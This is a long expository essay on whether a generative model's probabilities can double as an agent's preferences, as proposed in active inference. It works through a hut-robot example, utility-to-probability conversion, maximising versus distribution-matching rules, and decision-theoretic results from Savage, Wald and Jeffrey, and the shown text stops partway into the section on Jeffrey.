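# Can a generative model's own probabilities be an agent's preferences?

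## The question and the concepts it needs

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects and what it wants. The usual account represents these separately. A model of the world assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, uses rewards for the same purpose as utilities. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the largest sum. New evidence changes only the probabilities, and a change of taste changes only the utilities.

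Some researchers want to drop the utility function and use one probabilistic model for both beliefs and preferences. Most of them work on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about observations that are preferred under its model. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, explains the mechanism to Daniel Filan with the example of a cup of tea. A person predicts that a cup will be in their hand in a few seconds. The cup isn't there now, so the prediction is in error. The person can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. Proponents hold that the same equations govern perception, which revises predictions, and action, which makes them come true.

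The claim that this makes utility unnecessary is an old one in the field. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, taught a simulated agent to solve the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope. They reported that they did not need the notions of reward, value or utility.

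### Why one model would be welcome

The idea is appealing partly because utility functions are hard to specify. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) gives the example of an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. A utility function would have to score every possible building, and simple features such as height or stonework quality would not give the right scores. The architect has a detailed ideal of how the parts fit together, but may not know whether they prefer a 40% chance of one cathedral to a 60% chance of another. Ngo therefore suggests describing goals as "goal-models", which are the same type of thing as world-models but represent how the agent wants the world to be. He calls this proposal inchoate because he does not know what a world-model is.

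Another complaint is that utility explains too little. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, argue that the concept is circular, because optimal behaviour is defined as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* repeats the charge and adds that value functions can represent preferences without explaining where they come from. This is fair against anyone who uses a utility function to explain why an animal wants food. But many decision theorists never meant utility functions to explain preferences, and the same complaint applies to a probability distribution that a designer writes in by hand.

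Another possible benefit is simplicity. A model can learn to predict from data without anyone specifying the right predictions in advance. If its predictions also supplied the goal, one learned object would replace two. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) claims a further benefit, that an agent makes safer and more easily explained decisions when its goals and commitments are explicit in its world model. How far these benefits can be achieved depends on exactly what is being proposed, which is easier to see with a small numerical example.

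### A robot in a hut

A robot lives in a mountain hut with a stove. Its thermometer reads either "warm" or "cold", and these readings are the only outcomes. The robot cannot see into the stove, so it must infer whether a fire is burning. A feature of the world that has to be inferred in this way is called a hidden state. A fire always makes the hut warm. Without a fire, the sun warms it on one day in five.

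A generative model is a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes that can be used to predict or sample data. The robot's model contains the facts just listed and the probability of a fire under each policy. A policy is a rule or sequence of actions that the agent may follow. If the robot does nothing, the embers catch by themselves with probability 0.125, so the probability of warm is 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3. If it lights the stove, the fire takes with probability 0.75, so the probability of warm is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. The robot's predictive distribution for a policy gives the probability of each future outcome if it follows that policy. This distribution is 0.3 warm and 0.7 cold for doing nothing, and 0.8 warm and 0.2 cold for lighting the stove.

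On the usual account, the robot also needs a utility function. If being warm is worth 1 and being cold is worth 0, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.3 and lighting the stove has 0.8, so the robot lights the stove.

The alternative is a preference distribution, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a goal, in which a high probability means the outcome is wanted. The robot's preference distribution assigns 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold. The 0.9 does not come from counting warm days, and it would be a badly wrong forecast under either policy.

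Comparing a forecast with a goal of this kind requires three quantities from information theory. The first is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the robot does nothing, the surprise under the forecast is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats, for a cold hut and 1.20 nats for a warm one. Under the preference distribution, it is 2.30 nats for cold and 0.11 for warm, so a cold hut is much more surprising relative to the goal than to the forecast. Much of the literature describes agents that "minimise surprise" without specifying which distribution supplies the probabilities, although the choice can change the result greatly.

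Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution under itself, and measures its spread. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. For the do-nothing forecast and the preference distribution it is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats.

The order matters: with the two distributions swapped the result is 0.79. Throughout, the forecast comes first.

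| | Does nothing | Lights the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of warm | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Expected utility | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of the forecast (nats) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from forecast to preference (nats) | 1.03 | 0.04 |

A robot that picks the policy with the smallest divergence also lights the stove. It has reached the same decision with probabilities alone.

### Three readings of the proposal

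That result is real, but it supports less than it may seem to. The idea that a model's probabilities can be an agent's preferences can be read in at least three ways, some of which require more of the model than others.

**A probability distribution can express a goal.** This is the weakest reading, and it keeps the goal separate from the forecast. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025), a review of how active inference relates to older theories of choice, explicitly adopts it. The agent in that paper has a generative model and a separate preference distribution, which is fixed from outside and whose logarithm serves as a utility function. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) defends a stronger version of this reading, in which preferences are probabilistic by nature and rewards are an indirect way of stating them.

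The test here is mathematical. It is whether, for a given utility function, there is a distribution and a rule for using it that together pick the same policies. The rule matters as much as the distribution. Suppose the robot could also switch on a furnace that warms the hut without fail. Expected utility favours the furnace, but minimising divergence from the preference distribution favours the stove. The furnace's divergence is 0.11 nats and the stove's is 0.04, because the furnace makes the hut warm with probability 1 and the target is 0.9.

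Even if a model passed this test, someone would still have to decide what the agent should want. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that designers generally have to specify the preference distribution in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function. In their experiment, the choice of distribution affected how reliably simulated agents crossed a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Four groups of ten agents differed only in their preference distributions. In one group, the distribution traced a route by putting nearly all its probability on a single square at each step, and every agent reached the goal from the eighth episode on. Agents whose distribution marked only the final goal did much worse. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50, and after it recovered, at least 60% of them reached the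 goal in most episodes.

**The model that makes the predictions can also encode the goal.** *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this reading. It multiplies a purely predictive model of future states, observations and actions by "preference priors", which are larger for desired states and observations, then rescales the result into a probability distribution. For the robot that does nothing, warm gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and cold gets 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After rescaling, the probability of warm is 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79.

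The robot has not touched the stove, yet its combined model now gives the hut a 0.79 probability of being warm. Nuijten and colleagues describe this as a known difficulty, "optimistic inference", in which taking the goal as given shifts the model towards futures where things happen to go well. They adopt a correction that stops a plan from relying on luck. The forecast of 0.3 can also be recovered by leaving out the preference factor, as long as the two factors are kept separate. But someone who had only the 0.79 could not tell whether the hut is usually warm or the robot would like it to be.

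Another way to put a goal inside a model is to hold one of the agent's beliefs artificially high. Ngo gives an example in *agents as webs of beliefs*. A runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race after training and 0.04 without it, and expects to train with probability 0.25, so the overall chance of winning is 0.12. If the belief in winning is then fixed at 0.28, raising the probability of training to 0.75 makes the beliefs consistent again and moves the runner towards the goal. But a runner who wants to win should train for certain, and the 0.75 results only from the choice of 0.28. If the belief is fixed above 0.36, even certain training can't make the beliefs consistent, so some other belief has to change.

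The hut robot has this problem. Its only tool is the stove, and no mixture of lighting it and leaving it alone makes the hut warm more than 80% of the time. If the robot must assign a probability of 0.9 to the hut being warm, it can make its beliefs consistent only by overestimating how likely the stove or the sun is to warm the hut.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, avoid the problem by keeping preferences out of the generative model. They use a "forecast" distribution for what the agent predicts and a "target" distribution for what it wants to reach. Their disagreement with Nuijten and colleagues is largely about where the formalism puts preferences, because both keep preferences distinct from predictions. It becomes substantive when a single belief has to serve as both forecast and goal. One could test this reading by checking whether an agent whose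 model merges the two still predicts accurately and chooses well.

**The agent's actual predictions are its goal.** This reading does not use the figure of 0.9. The agent learns what tends to happen and acts to keep it happening. Friston, Adams and Montague write that "value is evidence", meaning that the value of an observation is its log-probability under the agent's own model, or negative surprise. Suppose the robot has spent years doing nothing and has learned that the hut is cold seven days in ten. Under that model, cold has 0.36 nats of surprise and warm has 1.20, so the robot should prefer cold and leave the stove unlit.

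Kulveit explains in his conversation with Filan that, without some addition, an active inference agent would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable, and nothing would drive it to do what evolution favours. The usual addition is a "fixed prior", such as a belief about body temperature that no evidence can shift. This works, but a belief that ignores evidence because the designer wants the outcome or evolution favours it is a preference distribution. To test whether predictions alone can be goals, one would have to take an agent that learned all its predictions, without anyone marking any outcome as preferred, and see what it pursues.

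Evidence for the weaker readings is nonetheless used to support this one. Friston, Adams and Montague demonstrate that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. They absorb the cost function (a utility function with the sign reversed) into the model, so that the agent expects its own movements to keep costs low. This shows that a model can encode a goal, but they start with the cost function and don't derive a goal from predictions that lacked one. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, the agent "believes" that her actions will lead to good outcomes, and the probabilities in that belief come from a formula applied to the payoffs. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* has agents choose policies that make observations less surprising and, in the same passage, hold goals as prior beliefs about preferred states, as if the two were equivalent.

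Champion and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to notation. Authors who write preferences as P(o; C), the probability of an observation o under preference parameters C, sometimes drop the C, leaving P(o), which looks just like the model's ordinary probability for that observation. Some earlier papers treat the two as the same.

The favourite examples don't separate the three readings either. According to *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference*, a body temperature near 37°C is evidence of a person's continued existence, so people seek out that temperature. In a healthy person indoors, 37°C is the usual temperature, the expected one and the one the body needs, so the example fits all three readings equally well. A walker lost in a snowstorm is closer to the robot in its hut, because the walker expects to get colder but doesn't want to. Behaviour can reveal whether a forecast or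 a wish is guiding the agent only when the two differ in this way.

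## Turning utilities into probabilities and back

In the hut, a utility function and a preference distribution sent the robot to the same stove. A formula converts one into the other. Suppose that every outcome x has a utility U(x), and that each extra unit of utility should multiply an outcome's probability by the same factor. The logarithm of the probability then rises in a straight line with utility:

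ln p(x) = βU(x) − ln Z.

The positive number β sets the factor, which is e^β per unit. Z is the sum of exp(βU(x)) over all the outcomes, and subtracting its logarithm makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking exponentials gives

p(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Z,

or p(x) ∝ exp(βU(x)), where ∝ means "proportional to". Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. Solving for the utility gives the way back:

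U(x) = (1/β) ln p(x) + a constant.

With β = 1, utilities of 1 for warm and 0 for cold become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The same utilities give the robot's target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when β = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Other increasing functions would also turn utilities into probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, argue for the logarithm. They require a reward to be a real number, to be higher for one event than for another exactly when the first is more probable, and to add up across events. For example, the reward of drinking coffee and eating a croissant equals the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. The corresponding probabilities multiply, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The reward of an event with probability p must therefore be k log p for some positive k.

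Ortega and Braun's theorem depends mostly on the requirement that more probable events be more rewarding. They motivate it by noting that an observer might take the histories a system tends to produce as the ones it prefers, the same inference that led to the conclusion that the robot prefers a cold hut. The theorem gives the formula to use if one already accepts the link between probability and desirability, but it doesn't support the link itself. Oddly, the formula also gives the event "warm or cold" the highest reward any event can have, ln 1 = 0, because the event is certain, even though it guarantees neither warmth nor cold.

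### What the conversion needs and what it loses

Someone has to choose β. If warm is worth 10 instead of 1 and β stays at 1, the probabilities become 0.99995 and 0.00005. In expected utility theory the preferences are still the same, because multiplying every utility by ten never changes which action has the largest expected utility. The same preferences can therefore make warmth somewhat more likely or almost certain, depending on β and the scale of the utilities.

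Theories of limited reasoning provide one principled source for β. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes an agent that starts with default probabilities p₀ for its options. It maximises expected utility minus a penalty for departing from those defaults, equal to 1/β times the KL divergence from p₀. It therefore chooses option x with probability p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). A tight limit on information processing means a low β and choices close to the default, while a very high β means that the agent almost always picks the best option. Suppose the hut robot's default is to light the stove half the time. Its expected utilities are 0.8 for lighting the stove and 0.3 for doing nothing, so it lights the stove with probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 10. But these are probabilities of the robot's own choices, and they don't determine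 what β a designer should use for a distribution over outcomes. An agent with no limit on information processing also has no β of this kind.

Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities. Utilities of 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 1 and 0, because adding the constant multiplies both exp(βU(x)) and Z by the same factor. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) takes as an axiom that only differences in utility matter. Losing the constant doesn't affect choices among outcomes, but a robot that finds every outcome very good can end up with the same distribution as one that finds every outcome very bad.

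Z must also be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many outcomes. Ortega and Braun state that the conversion works for any utilities with an upper limit, even over an infinite list of outcomes, but this needs a further condition. If infinitely many outcomes are all worth 0, each adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and no probability distribution results. In an online discussion of active inference, Sennesh claimed that any utility function can become a distribution as long as it doesn't grow too fast, but that holds only with a suitable starting distribution. For example, if an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in the world, exp(βU) alone has an infinite sum. Multiplying it by a starting distribution p₀ that halves with each extra paperclip makes the sum finite, but only for β below ln 2, or about 0.69.

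Giving an outcome a preference probability of zero also needs care, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent that maximises expected log probability will reject any policy with the slightest chance of that outcome, whatever else the policy offers, even if the designer only meant that the outcome was unwanted.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose the thermometer's log has separate entries for "warm and sunny" and "warm and cloudy", each worth 1, while cold is still worth 0. With β = 1, the total probability of warm rises from 0.73 to 0.84, although the robot's tastes haven't changed. The difference in log probability between either warm outcome and cold is still 1, so the split doesn't affect an agent that looks only at log probabilities, but it does affect one that tries to reproduce the distribution.

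### Maximising and matching

A preference distribution also needs a rule for using it. Let q be the predictive distribution for a policy and p the preference distribution. One rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected log probability. By the conversion formula, this equals

Σ q(x) ln p(x) = β Σ q(x)U(x) − ln Z.

Since β is positive and Z is the same for every policy, the ranking is the same as the ranking by expected utility. Choosing the top-ranked policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever positive value β has.

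The other rule is to choose the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the target. Writing out the divergence shows how the two are related:

KL(q, p) = −(entropy of q) − (expected log probability).

An agent that minimises the divergence maximises expected log probability under the target plus the entropy of its forecast, which rewards uncertain forecasts. This is matching, because the divergence is smallest when outcomes occur as often as the target specifies.

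The two rules gave different answers about the furnace, and a choice between two heaters shows why. The robot's target probability for warm is still 0.9. It can buy either a heater that always works or one that works 90% of the time.

| | Always works | Works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of warm | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected log probability (nats) | −0.105 | −0.325 |
| Entropy of the forecast (nats) | 0 | 0.325 |
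| KL divergence from the target (nats) | 0.105 | 0 |

A maximising robot buys the reliable heater, but a matching robot buys the unreliable one, because it treats 0.9 as the fraction of days the hut should be warm, and the reliable heater would exceed that. This is a mistake if the designer obtained 0.9 by converting a utility function. In that case, the designer used 0.9 to express how much better warm is than cold, and nobody wanted the hut to be cold one day in ten.

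Rescaling the utilities can also change a matching robot's choice. With utilities of 10 and 0 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.00005 for the reliable heater and 0.675 for the other heater, so the matching robot now buys the reliable one. The entropy bonus hasn't changed, but the larger difference in utility now outweighs it.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls the two rules "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. It illustrates the difference with a target that has two humps, centred on 1 and 4, and a forecast that could also have two humps. A computer adjusted the forecast under each objective. The forecast collapsed into a sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost perfectly under the divergence objective.

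Confusing the rules can make the conversion look inexact. In one online discussion, a commenter wrote that maximising expected log probability under p ∝ exp(U) is exactly the same as maximising expected utility. Another replied with a counterexample in which one state is worth 0.001 and the other 0, so the converted distribution is almost even. Action A brings about the better state with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5. A has the higher expected utility, but the objector calculated a score of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B by averaging the logarithm of the forecast under the target. The formula above instead averages the logarithm of the target under the forecast, which gives A the higher score. The objector acknowledged this but doubted that inference normally works in that order. The first commenter conceded that the formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy.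 This is true of matching, under which B does better, with a divergence near zero against 0.64 for A, but maximising expected log probability is exactly equivalent to maximising expected utility.

Millidge and colleagues see advantages in matching. When observations depend on hidden states, the entropy of the observations is the information they are expected to give about those states plus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the states. An agent that gains from entropy therefore has a reason to explore, but it gains just as much from noise. If the unreliable heater fails at random and the robot learns nothing from the failures, the whole 0.325 nats is noise, and the matching robot still accepts the heater's unreliability to get it.

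They also suggest that matching explains a well-known experimental result. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the poorer option about 10% of the time, even though always choosing the better one would earn more. An agent would behave this way if its target were a 90/10 split over its own choices. But Millidge and colleagues define the target over observations. If the observations are "paid" and "not paid", and the target for "paid" is 0.9, an agent matches it perfectly by always choosing the better option. Splitting its choices 90 to 10 would earn a payment only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The explanation therefore needs either a target of 0.82 or a target over choices, and the payoffs don't justify either.

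### When a coin flip beats both outcomes

Matching conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if an agent is indifferent between two prizes, replacing one with the other in a lottery (a gamble with known probabilities) should make no difference to it.

Suppose a traveller's target gives probability 0.5 to a holiday by the sea and 0.5 to one in the mountains. A certain trip to either place has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the traveller is indifferent between them. The certain trip to the sea is equivalent to a coin flip that gives the sea on either side. By the axiom, the traveller should be indifferent to replacing the sea with the mountains on one side. But that replacement reduces the divergence from 0.69 to 0, so the traveller prefers the new coin flip to either certain trip.

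No utility function over the two destinations can reproduce this preference, because the expected utility of a coin flip is the average of the two destinations' utilities, and an average can't be larger than both. The violation of the axiom comes entirely from the entropy term. Expected log probability is also a weighted average, so maximising it alone satisfies the axiom.

Matching can reward unpredictability rather than variety, so a defender of matching can't justify it by saying that the traveller likes variety. Suppose the traveller plans two holidays and wants each to follow the 0.5/0.5 target independently of the other. Each of the four possible sequences then has a target probability of 0.25. A fixed plan to go to the sea one year and the mountains the next has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and so does a fixed plan to go to the sea both years. Someone who liked variety would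 alternate. Flipping a coin for each holiday has a divergence of zero, although half the time it sends the traveller to the same place twice.

An expected utility maximiser can like variety without violating the axiom if it treats the whole sequence as the outcome and gives mixed sequences a higher utility. Treating sequences as outcomes doesn't help matching much. If the target gives 0.5 to each of the two mixed sequences, the matching traveller still prefers a coin flip between them to choosing either one.

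People sometimes want the randomness itself. A parent with one ticket and two children may prefer flipping a coin to giving the ticket to either child, because the flip is fair. Expected utility theorists can answer that winning a fair draw is a different outcome from being the favourite, and give it a different utility. This saves the axiom, but outcomes must then include how they came about. The frequencies can also be the goal. A designer who wants a chess program to play each opening as often as human players do has a good reason to use matching. In the heater example, 0.9 was meant as a strength of preference, so breaking the axiom is a defect.

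### Conditioning on success

Control as inference, an approach from machine learning, turns planning into a question about evidence. It adds a yes-or-no variable called "success" to the model, with a probability that depends on the outcome. Rewards r(x) are zero or negative, so exp(r(x)) is a valid probability of success. The planner then supposes that success has occurred and uses Bayes' rule to work out which action probably led to it:

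p(a | success) ∝ p(a) Σ p(x | a) exp(r(x)).

Gottwald and Braun point out that a preference distribution can supply the success probabilities. In the hut, success has probability 0.9 when it is warm and 0.1 when it is cold. Doing nothing succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and lighting the stove with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If both actions were equally probable beforehand, lighting the stove has probability 0.74/1.08, or about 0.69, given success. Conditioning on success brings back the problem of optimistic inference.

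This is close to maximising but not the same, because the formula averages exp(r), whereas an agent with utility r averages r itself. Suppose one action leads for certain to an outcome with a success probability of 0.3, and another leads with equal chances to outcomes with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01. The gamble has a slightly higher chance of success, 0.305, but a much lower expected log probability, −2.56 against −1.20. The rule satisfies the independence axiom, because the chance of success is an expected utility with exp(r) as the utility, but it takes more risks than an agent with utility r.

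Computing p(a | success) exactly is often too hard, so programs approximate it. Millidge and colleagues show that a common approximation maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning method, works this way. It gets a bonus for varied actions, rather than for varied outcomes as the matching robot does. The bonus leads the program to try actions at random, which Millidge and colleagues argue is too slow when there are many possible actions and rewards are rare.

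### Fully probabilistic design

Fully probabilistic design, a control engineering method developed largely by Miroslav Kárný and colleagues, starts from matching. The designer describes the ideal behaviour of the agent and its surroundings together. *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020) explains that this ideal model replaces a reward function. One part describes how the system should respond, and the other describes how often the agent should take each action.

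In *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, Kungurtsev and Russo (2026) treat the real loop as a distribution over sequences of states and actions. The system's dynamics are fixed, and the agent controls only the probabilities of its actions. It chooses them to minimise the KL divergence from the real loop to the ideal one. The best probability for each action is its ideal probability multiplied by exp(−ω), with the results rescaled so that they sum to one. Here ω measures how far the action's consequences, now and later, depart from the ideal. A computer can calculate these probabilities in one pass from the last step to the first.

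For one step in the hut, ω is just the divergence for each action, 1.03 for doing nothing and 0.04 for lighting the stove. Suppose the designer doesn't care which action the robot takes and sets the ideal probability of each to 0.5. The solution is then to light the stove with probability 0.73. The robot passes up the better action the other 27% of the time because the method treats the designer's indifference as a preference for an even split.

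The designer can recover expected utility by making the ideal joint probability of an action and an outcome proportional to p₀(a) p(x | a) exp(βU(x)), where p(x | a) is the agent's own forecast. The forecast then appears in both the real loop and the ideal one, so it cancels out of the divergence, and the bonus for uncertain outcomes disappears. The best policy becomes proportional to p₀(a) exp(β × expected utility of a), which is Gottwald and Braun's rule for an agent with limited reasoning. As β grows, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility almost every time. So a matching rule can produce maximising behaviour, but only if the ideal already contains the forecast. That again mixes the agent's beliefs with its wishes, a problem that also arises in decision theory.

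Kungurtsev and Russo note that neuroscientists call the ideal distribution a "generative model". In that usage the term covers what the agent aims at, so a reader who takes it to mean a forecast will misread the theory. Their contribution is to replace the KL divergence with Tsallis divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable setting for how much rare events count. A perfect match has a divergence of zero under any of them, so the agent would still choose the unreliable heater. But when no policy matches the target exactly, the choice of measure can affect which policy comes closest, and the target alone doesn't determine which measure to use.

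### One target, several rules

Gottwald and Braun compare the main proposals on a single small problem. There are three possible outcomes, with target probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The safe action always produces the first outcome. The risky action produces the second or the third with equal probability. The agent starts with no preference between the actions, and each rule gives a probability of choosing each one. These are the probabilities that follow from Gottwald and Braun's set-up:

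| Rule | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the target | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Conditioning on success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility, with log probability as utility | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Early active inference | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Later active inference, hidden state fixes the outcome | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Later active inference, outcome random given the hidden state | 0.54 | 0.46 |

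Conditioning on the target means drawing a goal from the preference distribution and then inferring which action would have led to it. Only the safe action leads to the first outcome, so the agent chooses it one time in three. Gottwald and Braun object that this rule ignores whether a goal is achievable. Suppose a gambler's target is 0.9 for being rich and 0.1 for being comfortable. A lottery ticket makes the gambler rich one time in a million and otherwise ruins them, while saving always makes them comfortable. Since only the ticket can make the gambler rich, they buy it nine times out of ten. Conditioning on success instead weights how desirable an outcome is by how likely the action is to produce it, so the gambler almost always saves.

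In the three-outcome problem, conditioning on success gives a tie, because the risky action's average target probability is 1/3, the same as the safe action's. Expected utility is slightly higher for the safe action, because the logarithm falls more from 1/3 to 1/6 than it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. To make the rules comparable, the table applies the exponential formula with β = 1 to the expected utilities, but a strict maximiser would choose the safe action every time.

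Early active inference scores actions by their divergence from the target, so it favours the risky action, which spreads its outcomes across two-thirds of the target. Later versions subtract a penalty for observations that remain unpredictable even when the agent knows the hidden state. In this example, the largest possible penalty cancels the entropy bonus, and the result is the same as for expected utility.

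The last two rows of the table have the same forecasts and target. They differ only in whether the randomness lies in the hidden state or in the observation it produces, yet the agent's favourite action changes. Gottwald and Braun question why anything beyond the predicted outcomes should matter for planning. This problem has only one decision, so a supporter of the penalty can't defend it here by saying that unreliable observations make later decisions harder.

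## Belief and desire in decision theory

Decision theorists usually try to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices, whereas an engineer who gives a robot a forecast and a target already knows which is which. If choices can't separate beliefs from desires, the distinction might be only a convention, and one probability distribution could perhaps represent both.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

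In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act assigns a payoff to each possible state of the world. If a person's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the payoffs such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probabilities seem to be unique, which would mean that a person's beliefs can be inferred from their bets.

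But they are unique only if each payoff is worth the same in every state, and the axioms can't guarantee that. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let p(s) be the person's probability for state s and u(x) the utility of payoff x. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as every state gets more than zero, and multiply the utility of each payoff in state s by p(s)/q(s). The contribution of each state to an act's expected utility is then

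q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x) = p(s)u(x),

exactly as before. Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same.

Suppose a hiker is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if it stays dry. By Savage's method, her probability of rain is 1/2. But her indifference fits a probability of 1/3 equally well if every prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. Baccelli borrows an explanation from Schervish and colleagues, in which the payoffs are sums of money in two currencies and the exchange rate depends on the event. The probabilities an observer infers then depend on which currency the observer treats as having a constant value.

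Further evidence about the weather doesn't help the observer tell the two descriptions apart. If the hiker rules out some states, the same products p(s)u(x) drop out of both descriptions, and they still rank her options identically. The observer could tell them apart if she had some influence over the weather. On the second description a prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain, so she would pay to make it rain, while on the first she wouldn't. Many economists hold that beliefs can be inferred from choices only when the agent has such influence. Baccelli disputes this, but agrees that the problem is serious for anyone who wants to define beliefs by choices.

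This ambiguity concerns an observer who sees only the hiker's choices. The two descriptions still imply different forecasts, and anyone who could read the hiker's probabilities could check them against the weather. If Savage's framework allows a theorist to drop either belief or desire, it is belief that can be dropped. A theorist can make q the same for every state and move everything the hiker believes about the weather into her utilities, but cannot move all her desires into q, because no probabilities for rain and dry weather can express a preference for tea over coffee in the rain.

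### The complete class theorem

Defenders of active inference often cite the complete class theorem from statistics to support the opposite move, dropping the cost function. In Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, a statistician sees data, chooses an action and incurs a loss that depends on the action and on an unknown state of the world. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible set of data. It is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low in every state and lower in some state. The theorem is that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule minimises average loss for some prior, an assignment of probabilities to the states before the data arrive.

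In that average, the prior probability of each state multiplies the loss in that state, so only the product affects the decision. Suppose the hut robot must decide each evening whether to fetch firewood in case of a storm. It gives a storm a prior probability of 0.1, and it assigns a loss of 9 to having no wood in a storm and a loss of 1 to a wasted trip. A second robot gives a storm a prior probability of 0.5 and assigns a loss of 1 to both mistakes. For the first robot, the products for storm and calm are both 0.9, and for the second they are both 0.5. The robots therefore always act alike, despite their different priors and losses. Both fetch wood exactly when the barometer reading is more probable before a storm than before calm weather.

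Statisticians can make use of this. *Relative Belief Inferences from Decision Theory* uses a loss equal to one divided by the prior probability of the true value, so the prior cancels out and the best estimate is the value whose probability the data raised most. The same fact makes it harder for psychologists to infer people's priors and losses from their estimates. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* considers people who estimate a quantity from slightly noisy sensations, with a loss equal to the size of their error raised to some unknown power. Changing the power from 2 to 4 does not change their predicted estimates if the prior is also multiplied by the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the senses register each value.

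Friston and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why prior beliefs can replace cost functions without changing behaviour. They concede that different pairs of prior and cost function can fit the same decisions, and they remove the ambiguity by putting everything into the prior. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* likewise cites it before proposing to treat cost functions as priors. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* goes further, using the theorem to argue that any neural network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference under some generative model by minimising its cost function.

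The theorem doesn't make goals and beliefs interchangeable. Whether a rule is admissible depends on the loss function, so the loss function has to be fixed before anyone can look for a prior. And a prior can't make up for every change of goal. Suppose a third robot loses 1 whenever it has wood in a storm or lacks wood in calm weather. No single prior would make it both fetch wood when the barometer points to a storm and stay in when the barometer points to calm, because it would have to think calm more likely even after the first reading and a storm more likely even after the second.

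Some papers state the theorem more loosely. According to *Observing the Observer (I)*, some pair of prior and loss function always makes the observed decisions optimal. This is trivially true if any loss function is allowed, because one that is zero everywhere makes every decision optimal.

Friston and colleagues also change the subject of the prior, from matters that Wald's statistician doesn't control, such as tomorrow's weather, to the agent's own future. In their version of the mountain-car problem, the agent starts with the belief that the car will end up at rest at the goal, and it acts to make that belief true. Wald's theorem neither requires nor justifies such a prior. Friston and colleagues also hold that some priors, such as the expectation of moving in a circle, match no value function over states. If so, priors and value functions over states aren't interchangeable, although a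 utility function over whole paths could still reward circling.

### Jeffrey's theory

Savage attached probabilities to states and utilities to payoffs, which are different kinds of thing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached both to propositions, such as "the hut is warm". Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V, which we can think of as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Jeffrey's theory looks like the most promising place to merge probability and desirability, because both apply to propositions.

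One rule connects them. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

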